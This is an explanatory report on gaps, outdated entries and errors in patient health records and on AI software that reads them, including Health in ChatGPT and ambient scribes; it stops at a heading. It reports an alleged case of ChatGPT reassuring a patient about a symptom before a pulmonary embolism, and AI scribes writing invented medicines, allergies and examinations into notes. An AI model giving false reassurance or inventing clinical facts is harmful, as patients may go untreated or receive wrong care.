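# Incomplete patient health records and automated clinical decisions

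## Patient access to health records and the software that uses them

An electronic health record is a clinic's or hospital's digital file on a patient, with diagnoses, medicines, test results and notes. Nearly every American hospital now lets patients download some of that file, and a growing number of programs can read it, explain it and give advice based on it. How far to trust such software depends a good deal on what the file contains and what it lacks.

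Suppose a patient connects her hospital's portal to a chatbot and asks whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. Her medicine list still shows a blood thinner that her doctor told her over the phone to stop. The chatbot warns her against ibuprofen because the two drugs together raise the risk of bleeding, but she no longer takes the blood thinner. The hospital stored the original prescription and the app copied it accurately, but nobody recorded the phone call. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), the announcement of the best-known product of this kind, warns that a medicine may stay on the list after the patient has stopped taking it.

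The harm here is small. She puts up with her sore knee or asks a pharmacist. If the software had been renewing prescriptions instead of answering questions, the same outdated entry could have led to her getting more of a drug that her doctor had taken her off.

### How a patient gets a copy

Part of a health record consists of coded entries with fixed fields, such as a diagnosis code, a drug with its dose and start date, or a potassium level with its unit. The rest is prose, such as visit notes and discharge summaries, which often contains the doctor's explanation of why a treatment ended. The provider-held record is the one in the hospital's own system. The patient-held record is the one a patient assembles from one or more providers, apps and devices, and it can differ from the provider-held record from the start.

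The older way for patients to get a copy of their records is the patient portal, a website where they sign in to read results, message the clinic and download files. Apps use an application programming interface (API), which lets one program request data from another. The standard format and interface for health records is FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), which splits a record into small units called resources, one for each laboratory result, allergy or prescription. The patient finds her hospital in the app, signs in with her portal password and agrees to share her record. The hospital's server then issues the app a digital key, which the app uses to request the resources it needs. Each prescription has a status field, which may read "active" or "stopped". If a prescription has been stopped but nobody at the hospital has changed the field, the app receives "active", and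 nothing in the entry shows that it is out of date.

American patients can get their health records through apps largely because of the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 and the federal rules that followed it. Earlier federal programmes had rewarded hospitals for letting patients view, download and transmit their records and send secure messages. The Cures Act rules went beyond this by requiring that patients be able to see the notes clinicians write about them and get their records electronically, at no cost, through an app of their choice. The rules also restrict "information blocking", which roughly means obstructing legitimate requests for electronic records. (European patients have access rights under separate laws.) Pennic (2025), in *Patient Access to Online Health Records Soars in 2024*, reports survey data in which access to online records more than doubled within a decade, though some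 of the increase came from the shift towards virtual care during the pandemic.

*Patient Engagement Capabilities Among Hospitals* (2025), from ASTP, the federal office for health technology policy, reports the latest national figures on hospitals, which come from a 2024 survey. It found that 99% of hospitals let patients view their information online, 96% let them download it and 95% show them clinical notes. Fewer hospitals offer access through apps, with 81% offering it in some form and 70% offering it through the FHIR data standard. Only about half of the hospitals that ASTP approached replied, and it weighted their answers to represent the rest. The figures are also based on what hospitals say they offer and don't measure what patients manage to do with it.

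ASTP's *Hospital Use of APIs to Enable Data Sharing* (2026) reports a somewhat higher figure from the same survey because it counts differently. About nine in ten hospitals gave patients access through some kind of API, 71% through a standards-based one such as FHIR and 16% through another type. The overall share had not changed since 2022.

Those averages hide large differences between hospitals. App access was offered by 71% of independent hospitals, against 86% of those that belong to a larger system. FHIR access was available at 83% of non-profit hospitals and 26% of for-profit ones. The most important figure in ASTP's survey may be that only 56% of hospitals let patients import records from other organisations into their portal. A patient who has seen doctors in several places may well have several portals, and an app that connects to one of them can receive an official-looking file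 that covers only a fraction of her care.

### Health in ChatGPT

The main example of mass use is Health in ChatGPT, a feature that lets OpenAI's chatbot use a person's own medical records. OpenAI opened it to a small group from a waiting list on 7 January 2026. It was then a separate space inside ChatGPT that could connect to US medical records, Apple Health (the iPhone's store of health and fitness data) and wellness apps such as MyFitnessPal. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) reported that more than 230 million people a week already asked ChatGPT about health.

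The records came through a partner, b.well, which says its network reaches 2.2 million healthcare providers and 320 health plans, laboratories and other sources. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health to connect data from health apps, medical records* describes a thirteen-step process that, among other things, cleans, reconciles, standardises and summarises the data before it reaches the chatbot. This probably removes a lot of clutter, but it also means the chatbot may work from material that differs somewhat from what the doctor typed.

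On 23 July OpenAI began offering the feature to adults across the United States, on the web and on iPhones, including those with free accounts. Users could connect Apple Health, records from supported hospital systems, One Medical (a primary care company) and Function Health (which sells laboratory testing). By then OpenAI counted more than 300 million people asking health questions each week, including people who had not connected a record. Among early users, more than 70% of health conversations had taken place outside the separate space, so OpenAI let ChatGPT use connected data in any conversation, with the user's permission, which means a medicine list can now affect an answer about restaurants.

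OpenAI has since widened the feature and made it less dependent on the user's questions. At launch, ChatGPT by default showed users a permission prompt before using their records. Since 14 September, people who newly connect their data no longer see that prompt under the standard settings, except before sensitive actions such as emailing health information to someone else (OpenAI, *ChatGPT release notes*, 2026). OpenAI says more than 70% of users had already turned the prompts off. By late October, ChatGPT could also send updates without being asked, for instance when new records arrived. On 19 November, OpenAI announced an expansion to Android phones, the desktop app and "dots", which are AI agents that keep working between conversations (Faisal, *ChatGPT Health Comes to Android*, 2026). The expansion also added reminders about preventive care.

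Unprompted messages matter more for the outdated medicine list than the new devices do. A patient who has just asked about ibuprofen is thinking about her medicines and may well notice the blood thinner in the reply. She gives less scrutiny to a reminder she didn't ask for, and if a missing record stops a reminder from being sent, she has no message to check.

Users can fix part of the problem themselves. During set-up they review their conditions and medicines, removing what no longer applies and adding what is missing. Later they can tell the chatbot that they have stopped a drug. But according to OpenAI's help page, *Health in ChatGPT*, such a correction changes only the user's profile in ChatGPT, which cannot edit the provider's record. The hospital keeps the old entry, and the next app to connect will copy it.

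OpenAI has maintained since January that the feature is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" and that it supports medical care without replacing it, but people do not always use chatbots that way. Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, had a massive pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs) in 2025 after weeks of asking ChatGPT about his symptoms. He sued OpenAI the day before the July launch, alleging that the chatbot had told him a new tenderness was not dangerous. His lawyers want a court to pause ChatGPT's health products until independent auditors have examined them. Austria (2026) points out in *If AI Reads Your Medical Record, It Should Show Its Work* that Winters used an earlier version without connected records. His case therefore bears on how much weight people give to a chatbot's reassurance, but provides little evidence about whether access to a record would have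 made the answers better or worse.

One comparable product is Oswell, an assistant for which the insurer Oscar Health imports members' records (Pennic, 2026, *Oscar Health and HealthEx Leverage TEFCA Individual Access to Bring Medical Records*). Another is a connector that carries laboratory results and clinicians' notes into ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity (Pennic, 2026, *Function Launches Health Data Connector for ChatGPT, Claude, and Perplexity*).

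### Good data for one purpose, bad for another

Researchers on health data define data quality as the degree to which data meet the requirements of their intended use. A framework that Kahn and colleagues published in 2016 gave the field much of its shared vocabulary. *A Practical Approach to Assessing the Completeness of Electronic Health Records*, by Lim, An and colleagues, summarises the framework's three headings as completeness, conformance (whether values follow the agreed format) and plausibility (whether they are believable). In 2017 Weiskopf and colleagues proposed a variant with plainer names, in which data should be complete, correct and current.

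For a record that travels from clinic to app to chatbot, provenance belongs on the list as well. The four terms mean the following here:

- Completeness is the degree to which a record holds the facts that a given use needs.
- Correctness is agreement between an entry and the facts about the patient at the time it describes.
- Currency is whether the entry still holds when someone relies on it.
- Provenance is information on who recorded an entry, when, from what source, and who changed it later and how.

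The blood thinner entry was correct when the doctor made it, but it is now out of date. Decent provenance data might have revealed this by showing that nobody had updated the prescription for ten months. Whether the outdated entry matters depends on what the record is used for. A specialist who wants to know every drug the patient has ever taken needs it, but in a check for current drug interactions it is an error.

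Lim and colleagues examined a research database built from the records of 1,798,153 patients at a South Korean university hospital. About 4% of its 643 million measurements had missing or otherwise unusable values, which a study of laboratory trends could probably tolerate. But the database contained no clinicians' notes, so it would be a poor source for finding out why patients stopped a treatment. Another table, meant for periods on a constant dose, was empty, most likely because nobody had run the script that calculates those periods from the prescriptions. A simple count of blanks would have suggested that medication data were missing, when only the conversion was unfinished.

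### Training data and the record of one patient

A medical AI system can receive incomplete data both in training and in use. Developers train a model on data from many people, and this shapes how it responds to everyone. If the training data contain few tests from poor or rural patients, the model may do badly for all such patients, and none of them can see why. When someone later gives the trained model one patient's record, a gap in that record affects the answers about her, and she can sometimes fill it by typing a sentence.

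More training cannot add a missing allergy to a patient's file, although it may make a model more likely to ask about allergies. The patient's own wording is also part of the input. In *A Houston Methodist physician wants patients using ChatGPT Health* (Benton, 2026), Jordan Dale, chief health AI officer at Houston Methodist Hospital, says that AI answers fall short when patients omit context.

OpenAI stated in its July announcement and on its October help page that it does not train its foundation models on connected records or conversations that use them, whatever setting the user has chosen. Faisal wrote in late November that the user's training setting determines whether such conversations are used for training. OpenAI's pages are a stronger source than a short news item, but they predate a November revision of its health privacy notice, so the current notice is worth checking.

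### Four degrees of automation

The harm from a bad entry also depends on how much people let the software do. The least automated software explains a laboratory report in plain language and leaves every choice to the reader.

Some software goes further and recommends a course of action or flags a patient as high-risk, but a person still decides. Hospitals have used such software for some time. Becker's Hospital Review's *Are hospitals actually using AI?* cites a federal report showing that 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI built into their record systems in 2024. ChatGPT's reminders about preventive care arguably belong in this category too, despite its disclaimer.

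The term "automated clinical decision" covers choices that software makes with or without a clinician's approval, but not explanations or recommendations. When approval is required, the software chooses a specific action, such as renewing a particular drug at a particular dose for ninety days, and the choice takes effect once a clinician signs. When software decides alone, its choice takes effect before any clinician has looked at the case, though someone may review a sample afterwards. Utah is running a pilot in which an AI system renews prescriptions.

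A clinician's signature on an automated renewal offers less protection than it seems to if the clinician works from the same medication list as the software. If the list still shows an active prescription for a blood thinner that the patient has stopped taking, it can lead the software to renew the drug and the clinician to approve it. The patient knows for certain that she stopped, and she can object when software explains her record to her. Software that renews her prescription gives her that chance only if it is designed to ask her before the renewal goes through.

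## What is missing from the record a patient can download

A fact that never reaches a chatbot can mislead it, just as an outdated entry for a blood thinner can. Suppose the woman with the sore knee told her doctor at her last check-up that ibuprofen once gave her a bleeding stomach ulcer, which was treated at a hospital in another city. The ulcer matters more to her question than anything on her medicine list. For the chatbot to take it into account, her doctor must have written it down, or she must have connected the other hospital's portal. The hospital's interface then has to send the entry, the app has to be able to read its format, and she has to be willing to share it.

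Researchers have measured losses at most of these points, but in different patients and using different metrics, so multiplying their figures together would not give the share of facts that remains at the end.

### Never written down

Finding what a doctor left out of a note requires a second account of the visit. For *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues (2024) filmed 49 visits to 11 clinicians at US Department of Veterans Affairs clinics. Two reviewers compared each transcript with the clinician's note. Only 15 of the 49 notes covered the medical issues that patients had raised, and 22 covered the psychosocial issues that patients had raised. In comparison, 45 notes covered the psychosocial issues that clinicians had raised.

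Weiner and colleagues conclude that most issues raised by patients never reached the notes. Their table seems to count the notes that left out at least one aspect of the visit, so the share of individual issues lost may be smaller. However, the clinicians had agreed to be filmed, which probably made them more careful than usual. An earlier study cited in the same paper avoided this problem by sending actors with rehearsed complaints to 36 physicians, who did not know which patients were actors. Over 105 visits, the physicians left 455 findings out of their notes, more than four a visit.

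Doctors seem to record the complaint more reliably than the advice. *Factors affecting the documentation of spoken safety-netting advice in routine GP consultations*, a British study from 2021, looked at 295 visits to family doctors. The doctors recorded 88% of the problems discussed, and always recorded the problem when the patient had come with only one. They told patients what to watch for and when to come back in 192 of the visits, but wrote that advice down in only 90. A patient who later asks a chatbot whether her symptoms call for another appointment would want that advice in her record.

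The gap looks even wider when patients report symptoms between visits. In *Patients' daily reporting of symptoms via mobile application*, patients logged a median of 25 different symptoms each, while their doctors recorded 7. About two-thirds of the patients' symptoms never rose above the mildest grade, and a doctor might reasonably leave out a passing headache. The result of *Making Symptoms Visible*, a 2026 study of children with cancer, is harder to dismiss. When children at home rated their pain in the top two categories, it appeared in their medical records in only 22% of cases, against 62.5% for children in hospital. Some children also reported tingling or numbness in their hands and feet, which can be a sign of nerve damage, but this appeared in none of the records. However, the researchers did not pass the ratings to the clinical team as they came in, so some symptoms may be missing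 from the records because nobody told the doctors about them.

Asking patients questions before an appointment can make the doctor's note more complete. Roemer, Wilhelmi and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of pre-visit computer-assisted history-taking with a structured copy-ready summary*, randomly assigned 43 patients at German clinics either to usual care or to a pre-visit questionnaire that screened for inflammatory rheumatic disease. The median note contained 46.9% of the items on a checklist after usual care and 100% with the questionnaire. The comparison is somewhat circular, since the checklist covered what the questionnaire asked and the doctors pasted its summary into the note almost word for word. The low score for usual care is also largely due to the orthopaedic clinic, where the median was 10%, compared with 75% in rheumatology. Doctors treating back pain may not have been screening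 for rheumatic disease. Still, the patients evidently had the information and were willing to enter it.

Another remedy is the ambient scribe, an AI tool that listens to the consultation and drafts the note. The doctor no longer has to remember what the patient mentioned, but the tool cannot record what both of them know and neither says aloud. One doctor interviewed for *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* had talked with a patient about weight loss, nutrition and blood pressure, all against the background of the patient's metastatic cancer, but the note did not mention the cancer. Another doctor had to coach patients to name the part of the body that hurt instead of pointing at it. A doctor who has known about the ulcer for years might never mention it while the scribe is listening.

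### Written only in free text

Even a conscientious doctor may record the ulcer in the visit note without adding it to the coded lists. *Clinical evaluation of MiADE*, a 2026 study of software that helps clinicians record diagnoses in coded form, first surveyed clinicians about their habits. Of 39 who answered about outpatient clinics, 18 said they always or usually used the problem list (the coded list of a patient's diagnoses) there. For ward rounds, 10 of 40 said the same. The researchers also observed clinicians in clinics, and all of those observed preferred free text.

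How much this matters depends on the software that receives the record. A language model can read a paragraph about an ulcer if the paragraph is included, but a program that checks new drugs against coded allergies and diagnoses will miss an ulcer described only in prose. *Exploring Technological Solutions for Interoperability Between Patient Electronic Medical Records*, a review of tools that copy patient records into disease registries, cites one study in which structured data were 100% complete and unstructured data less than 20% complete. One study of one system can't establish a general rate, but the size of the difference explains why registry designers like mandatory fields.

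A patient may be able to read a note on the portal while the app she has connected receives only coded entries, without the note's text.

### Held by another provider

A hospital that treats a patient's ulcer keeps its own file, which the patient's usual doctor may never see. Comparing medical records with insurance claims can reveal such gaps, because an insurer may get a bill wherever the patient is treated.

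*Evaluation of the completeness of a medical record dataset* (Kane, Stan and colleagues, 2026) compared medical records with insurance claims for 93 Americans with haemophilia B, a rare inherited bleeding disorder. All the authors work for the drug company Pfizer. The medical records came from PicnicHealth, which gathers patients' files from various providers, and the claims came from Komodo Health's database. Of 90 patients whose medical records listed a haemophilia medicine, only 11 (12.2%) had all of their listed medicines in the claims, and 50 had none.

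Those figures mainly show gaps in the claims. Entries that appear in the claims but not in the medical records are more relevant to the patient's copy. Twelve of the 90 patients had medicines in the claims that their medical records lacked. Among 86 patients with clotting tests in their medical records, 42 (48.8%) had laboratory entries in the claims that were missing from those records.

The laboratory figure is less reliable than the one for medicines. Claims identify a test by its billing code, but PicnicHealth's data had no such codes, so Kane and colleagues matched tests by words such as "coagulation" and accepted any match within seven days. They may have missed some tests that appeared in both sources under different names, and wrongly paired others. A billing code also shows only that someone charged for a test, which is less useful to the patient than the result. Even so, a patient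 who connects a single portal will often have less data than the people in this study, who had a serious lifelong disease and whose files a company had collected from several providers.

Claims cannot fully replace the medical record, either. The records gave haemophilia severity for 83 of the 93 patients, but the claims had no field for it.

### Matching records to the right person

A company or researcher who joins files from different places has to work out which ones belong to the same person. A patient who signs in to her own portal doesn't have this matching problem at that hospital, because the hospital has already linked her login to a file.

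Kane and colleagues used a common method that hides patients' names. Software takes the first name and surname (by sound, to allow for spelling differences), the sex and the date of birth, and turns them into an encrypted code called a token. Files with the same token are treated as belonging to the same person. The 93 patients in the medical records corresponded to 114 tokens in the claims, because 14 patients had more than one token, including one who had six, probably because their names appeared in different forms. Anyone who retrieved only one of those six would have seen a fraction of that patient's care. A technical fault also left two of the 93 patients unlinked until the tokens were regenerated.

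For 86 of the 93 linked patients (93%), the claims contained some sign of haemophilia, such as a diagnosis or a clotting treatment. Five of the other seven had a matching postcode, which brings the study's estimate of accuracy to as much as 98%. Nobody could check the names to confirm the matches. The check works fairly well for haemophilia B because a stranger with a similar name and the same birthday would almost certainly not have the disease. With a common disease such as diabetes, a wrong match could look convincing. A wrong match would also do a different kind of damage from a gap in the record, because it would add another person's facts to the patient's file.

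A national identity number makes it easier to match a patient's records. According to a review that Kane and colleagues cite, American social security numbers match people precisely, but health records often lack them. England has an NHS number for each patient, and *Concordance of Lung Cancer, Melanoma, and Renal Cell Cancer Diagnosis Information* used it, along with sex and date of birth, to follow 89,797 people with one of three cancers. The diagnoses in the cancer registry, family doctors' records and hospital admission records agreed in more than 70% of cases. Some of the disagreement may be legitimate, since a patient whose melanoma was removed in an outpatient clinic need not appear in hospital admission records. But even when a good identifier finds the right record, the diagnosis may be missing from it.

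### Not offered by the interface

An interface can send only the facts that its format has a place for. In *Measuring the Coverage of the HL7® FHIR® Standard in Supporting Data Acquisition*, Bikkanuri, Robins and colleagues (2024) checked whether the FHIR standard had a place for each of 768 items that American trauma, stroke and surgery registries collect. They found one for 613 items (80%), with coverage ranging from 71% for trauma to 92% for surgery. They call these rates optimistic because they worked from the written standard and assumed that a hospital had implemented all of it.

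In a working hospital system, the losses can be much larger. In *Follow the data*, App, Meyer and colleagues (2026) traced lung cancer patients' biomarkers, the features of a tumour that help doctors choose a drug. They picked ten patients whose hospital records contained results for all six biomarkers being studied, then checked what came through FHIR. Results for EGFR, KRAS and BRAF were missing for all ten patients, PD-L1 for nine, and ALK and ROS1 for eight each. Dates of birth, sex and race came through almost perfectly. In a further 20 patients chosen at random, at least 80% of the documented results for each type of test were missing. According to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, a review that cites the finding, the lost data are the data researchers most need.

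The likely reason is where the results are stored. A date of birth has its own field in every system, while a biomarker result may be on page three of a PDF from an outside laboratory. Cancer registries had to collect EGFR and ALK results, and for the 20 random patients the hospital's registry agreed completely with the hospital record on both. It was patchy on the biomarkers that registries didn't have to collect. So the results can be passed on if someone is required to give them a field. The study covered only 30 patients at one site, which used an early trial version of FHIR, and newer versions may do better. *Real-world evidence on data quality in precision oncology platforms* found the same general pattern in a tumour registry, which agreed with hospital records on sex, race and ethnicity in more than 90% of cases but on cancer stage in only 72.8%.

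A missing biomarker result is dangerous mainly because software may treat it as a negative one. If a patient's tumour has an EGFR mutation and the result never reaches her app, the app could give her a plausible account of treatment for a cancer without the mutation. *Molecular testing, first-line treatment patterns, and survival*, a study of lung cancer patients in Colombia, distinguishes "no mutation found" from "not tested or unknown". Its data show why this is necessary, since some entries were marked as untested even though the record contained a result.

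American law already provides part of the remedy. Rules under the Cures Act require certified record systems to be able to export everything they hold electronically on a patient, which is much more than the usual selection of FHIR resources. *Beyond compliance with the 21st Century Cures Act Rule* (2024) describes a working prototype that lets patients request this full export from an app. The patient makes the request on a web page, a hospital administrator manages it through a separate tool, and the server supplies the file once it is ready. Its developers released the prototype as open source and asked others to test it in real hospitals, so it shows that the idea is feasible but not that patients can use it everywhere.

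A full export would presumably have given the lung cancer patients their laboratory PDFs. It would still lack the ulcer that the doctor never wrote down and the records of a hospital that the patient forgot to ask. The app would also have more files to read, and they would be messier.

### Not read by the receiving app

Boyce, Premasiri and colleagues (2026) describe one such collection of records in *Registry Forge*. They built open-source software for a research registry on amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. The registry's 94 participants had used patient access to send in their records from 56 American health systems, and about a third had connected more than one system. The registry received 22,686 document files and, separately, 109,599 FHIR resources.

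Only 15.0% of the document files were full C-CDA documents, a structured format in which software can find medicines, diagnoses and results under labelled headings. Another 48.4% were fragments of web pages (HTML), 34.3% were notes in RTF, an older word-processing format, and 2.3% were PDFs. A program written only for C-CDAs would discard the other 85% of the files, possibly without displaying an error.

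An app that ignores the notes loses mostly the doctor's account of what happened and why. If the ulcer appears only in a visit note, it is probably in one of the discarded files. The app would not necessarily discard 85% of the facts, because one structured document can summarise years of care, while a web fragment may contain a single short note. The same laboratory result can also arrive both in a document and as a FHIR resource.

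The structured documents also had problems. About 36% of the observations coded in LOINC, a standard vocabulary for laboratory tests and other measurements, had a code but no readable name. Boyce and colleagues raised the proportion with names from 64% to 84% by looking up common codes. An app that skipped this step could show a patient a result without the name of the test. The researchers also had to delete 791 records that belonged to two test patients rather than real participants.

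All these figures come from one small registry and do not show which formats ChatGPT's suppliers or other commercial services can read. Boyce and colleagues note that they tested whether their software could open, link and convert files, but not whether the conversion preserved the files' clinical meaning. Their program skips any FHIR resource outside the 13 types it supports.

### Withheld by the patient

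Patients can keep information out of the file in several ways. They can stay silent in the consultation, ask the doctor not to record something, choose not to connect a portal to the app, or delete a condition when the app prompts them to review their history. A patient might do any of these because of an abortion, a psychiatric admission or a drinking problem, or simply because she doesn't want to share the information with the app.

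The evidence here consists of opinions and includes no rates. In *Guidelines for Patient-Centered Documentation in the Era of Open Notes*, some patients suggested that doctors could record only that a "challenging topic" had come up. Others preferred full notes because these helped them manage their care. Physicians in the same study advised against recording possible diagnoses they had not discussed with the patient. This advice is considerate, but it means that letting patients read their notes may change what doctors write in them.

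Recording the conversation could have a similar effect. In *Recruitment and Participation of Black Home Health Care Patients*, most clinicians thought audio recording made little difference to how patients talked to them, though some suspected it made patients less willing to discuss sensitive topics. Neither study counted how often anyone held something back.

Unlike the other gaps, a withheld fact is one the patient knows about. If she hides a drinking problem from a chatbot and it tells her that paracetamol is safe for her, she at least has reason to doubt the answer. She has no such warning when the interface fails to send a biomarker.

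### The All of Us comparison

The largest comparison between records obtained through patients and those obtained from providers comes from All of Us, a US government research programme that aims to enrol at least a million people. In *Robust replication of associations across patient-mediated and provider-sourced EHR data*, Zeng, Waxse and Denny (2026) studied 19,703 participants who had shared their records themselves, mainly by linking their patient portals (patient-mediated records), and 373,887 whose healthcare providers had sent the data directly (provider-sourced records).

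A participant counted as having a condition if its diagnosis code appeared at least twice in the record. For each condition, Zeng and colleagues divided the share of people who had it in the provider-sourced group by the share in the patient-mediated group. Across the 927 conditions with at least 20 cases in both groups, the median ratio was 5.12, and half of the conditions had ratios between 3.90 and 6.99. The diagnosis was significantly more common in the provider-sourced group for 97% of the 927 conditions. The ratio reached 34.5 for a broken thigh bone. The main exception was encephalitis, an inflammation of the brain, which was about three times as common in the patient-mediated group, possibly because people with a history of it were keener to join.

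It is tempting to conclude that a patient's download lacks four out of five diagnoses. But the two groups consisted of different people, and they differed in ways that affect health:

| | Patient-mediated | Provider-sourced |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 19,703 | 373,887 |
| White | 75.8% | 52.2% |
| Black | 4.5% | 17.7% |
| Hispanic | 7.9% | 18.8% |
| Female | 69.2% | 60.4% |
| College degree | 58.9% | 43.1% |
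| Household income under $25,000 | 16.1% | 24.5% |
| Health insurance | 97.2% | 92.6% |
| Median length of record | 12.8 years | 9.8 years |

Zeng and colleagues think most of the patient-mediated participants joined online, which favours people who are comfortable with technology and perhaps healthier. Healthcare organisations recruit people who come in for care, so frequent patients have more chances to be recruited. National estimates of disease support this explanation. The typical condition was 5.67 times as common in the provider-sourced group as in the country as a whole, and 1.84 times as common in the patient-mediated group. If the patient-mediated group had been average Americans whose downloads had lost four-fifths of their diagnoses, its disease rates should have been well below the national figures. Much of the difference between the two groups therefore seems to exist because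 the provider-sourced group was unusually sick, although diagnosis codes and national estimates do not define diseases in exactly the same way.

Zeng and colleagues matched each patient-mediated participant with a similar one from the provider-sourced group, based on sex, race and ethnicity, education, income, insurance, smoking, age when the record began, length of the record, and whether the programme had sequenced the participant's genome. Matching did not close the gap; the median ratio across all conditions was 5.59 before and 6.34 after.

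The researchers take this as further evidence that the patient-mediated group was healthier, which is plausible, but missing data would explain the matched result just as well. Matching people by income and schooling does not show whether someone without a diabetes code is free of diabetes or has a download that lacks the code. Zeng and colleagues accept that they cannot fully rule out less complete documentation in the patient-mediated records, and suggest that portals may cover outpatient care better than hospital care. The figure for broken thigh bones would fit that explanation, since the injury usually requires a hospital stay. Requiring two codes may also widen the gap, because a diagnosis that appears in the download only once does not count.

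The diagnoses that patient-mediated records do contain appear to be about as useful for research as those from providers. Zeng and colleagues tested whether each set of records could reproduce thousands of known links between genetic variants and diseases. The full provider-sourced group reproduced 49.1% of the links it tested and the patient-mediated group 5.9%, but most of that difference came from the number of participants. When the groups were matched and equal in size, the rates were 7.8% and 5.9%. With people of all ancestries pooled, 28 links had enough cases in both matched groups for a fair test, and each group reproduced 13 of them. Among participants of European ancestry, the provider-sourced group reproduced 8 of 13 links and the patient-mediated group reproduced 4.

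This is encouraging for geneticists, who can detect a link between a gene and diabetes even if many people with diabetes lack the code for it, as long as enough others have it. But it does little for a patient whose own diabetes is missing from the file her chatbot reads. To find out how often that happens, researchers would need both kinds of record for the same people. Each participant in the current data belongs to only one group, but Zeng and colleagues expect a future release to include people with both kinds of record.

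## Wrong, outdated and untraceable entries

A chatbot that finds no allergies listed in a record can ask the patient about them, but a plainly worded diagnosis gives it little reason to ask anything. One American patient found lung cancer recorded in a visit note, but had never had cancer, only a collapsed lung in 1976. *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors* (Bell, Delbanco and colleagues, 2020) analysed this patient's report and 355 others from patients who believed they had found a very serious mistake in their notes.

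### How false entries arise and persist

Doctors rarely write a note from scratch, because record systems let them copy text from the last visit and edit what has changed. This saves time, but any sentence they don't edit appears again under a new date. Bell and colleagues list copying among the known causes of errors, and it may explain why the record still described social drinking for the patient who had been sober for six years. Repetition also makes a mistake look more reliable. When the same statement appears in eight notes, a language model can't easily determine whether eight doctors asked the question or one did and the answer was copied.

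Diagnosis codes can be wrong for other reasons, partly because many exist for billing and statistics. In British hospitals, trained coders translate what doctors have written into the codes of the International Classification of Diseases. Quint and Brownrigg (2025), in *What Should Clinicians Know About How Coding Influences Epidemiological Research?*, explain that coders are allowed to code a diagnosis the doctor considers probable, but not one the doctor considers possible. The code omits the word "probable", so a suspicion that later tests ruled out can look the same as a confirmed disease. Coders often have little contact with the doctors whose notes they interpret. A code can also enter a record only because a doctor ordered a test for the disease. Researchers often guard against this by requiring a code to appear at least twice, as in the All of Us comparison.

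Medicine lists go out of date because patients often stop taking a drug without anyone recording it. Somebody has to enter a prescription before the pharmacy will supply a blood thinner, but the patient can stop taking the tablets without telling anyone.

A correctly typed number can still be wrong if it is recorded in the wrong unit. American laboratories usually report blood glucose in milligrams per decilitre, while many other countries use millimoles per litre, which gives a figure 18 times smaller. A fasting glucose of 95 is normal in milligrams per decilitre but would be a medical emergency in millimoles per litre, so software should catch that mix-up. It is less likely to catch a weight of 150 pounds recorded as 150 kilograms, because some people weigh that much, and a dose based on that weight would be more than twice what it should be. The ALS registry software from Boyce and colleagues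 leaves conflicting values for people to resolve later.

Data from wearables need a different kind of caution because some of the figures are estimates. A potassium result comes from a blood sample, whereas a watch estimates deep sleep by applying a formula to signals such as movement and pulse. Health in ChatGPT receives data from Oura, Garmin and WHOOP devices through Apple Health, and OpenAI warns that some scores may not transfer and that different apps may calculate a metric differently. ChatGPT also sends unprompted updates about new trends in these data, so someone who switches to another brand of watch could be told that her sleep has changed when only the formula has.

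### Errors in notes drafted by AI

Ambient scribes add things that nobody said, as well as leaving things out. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, put the same 142 consultations, most of them from existing research collections, through three commercial scribes and obtained 565 notes. An AI model searched the notes for possible errors. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each one, and a third settled disagreements. After this, 31.3% of the notes still had at least one error.

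The largest group of errors concerned allergies and medicines. One patient took ibuprofen for menstrual cramps, but the note listed nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible and the scribe recorded an aspirin allergy, which could lead a hospital to withhold aspirin during a heart attack. Two of the three scribes wrote physical examinations into the notes of telephone calls. One note attributed a patient's home temperature reading to a clinician and misrecorded it as 13.7°C.

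These figures describe drafts that no clinician had corrected. The scribes also had no access to a patient file, which in a real clinic might have supplied the patient's name and sex. Without the invented identities and dates, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%. The share depends even more on how strictly the reviewer judges, and it ranged from 28% to 97% when Fox and colleagues varied the standard on a sample of the notes. In blind checks, a physician co-author upheld 20 of 21 counted errors and an outside clinician upheld 12 of 12. But the two also upheld all 13 of the possible errors they saw that had been left out of the count. Either the strict count misses real errors, or clinicians tend to agree with whatever someone flags.

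Doctors who checked their own drafts found problems about as often. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), physicians at the University of California, Davis rated 356 drafts from their clinics in the summer of 2024. About two-thirds of the drafts raised no concerns. The physicians found omissions in 18%, invented statements in 11.5%, and wrongly included or misattributed details from the conversation in 9.3%. They judged that 5.3% contained an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it.

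It is less clear how reliably doctors correct such errors. In editing data for 960 notes, physicians left 14.9% unchanged. Most drafts had little wrong with them, so this need not mean carelessness. But some physicians changed about 2% of the words on average and one changed 69%, a gap that seems too large to come from differences in the drafts alone.

Error rates look much lower when counted per sentence. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Pimenta, 2025), a study with ties to a scribe company, reports invented material in 1.47% of sentences. If those errors fell at random, about three in ten 25-sentence notes would still contain at least one. Doctors' own notes are not fully reliable either. Fox and colleagues cite another company's study in which reviewers found invented material in 31% of AI-drafted notes and 20% of physician-written notes about the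 same visits.

Public buyers have sometimes given accuracy little weight. Before approving scribes, Ontario's purchasing agency sent the vendors recordings of two simulated visits. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports that 12 of the 20 approved products recorded a different drug from the one prescribed, and 9 invented content. Accuracy made up 4% of the score, so a product could get zero for it and still win approval. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026) relays the caveat that these findings apply to tools in use up to the summer of 2025 and that the technology is changing fast. Complaints have continued. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reports that Healthwatch England, a patients' watchdog, found such errors in the National Health Service, where 27 scribes are in use.

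Patients who need an interpreter may have more errors in their records. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes on simulated visits in which interpreters made ten errors in relaying what patients said. One scribe included eight of these errors in its notes, and the other included all ten.

### What patients find when they read their notes

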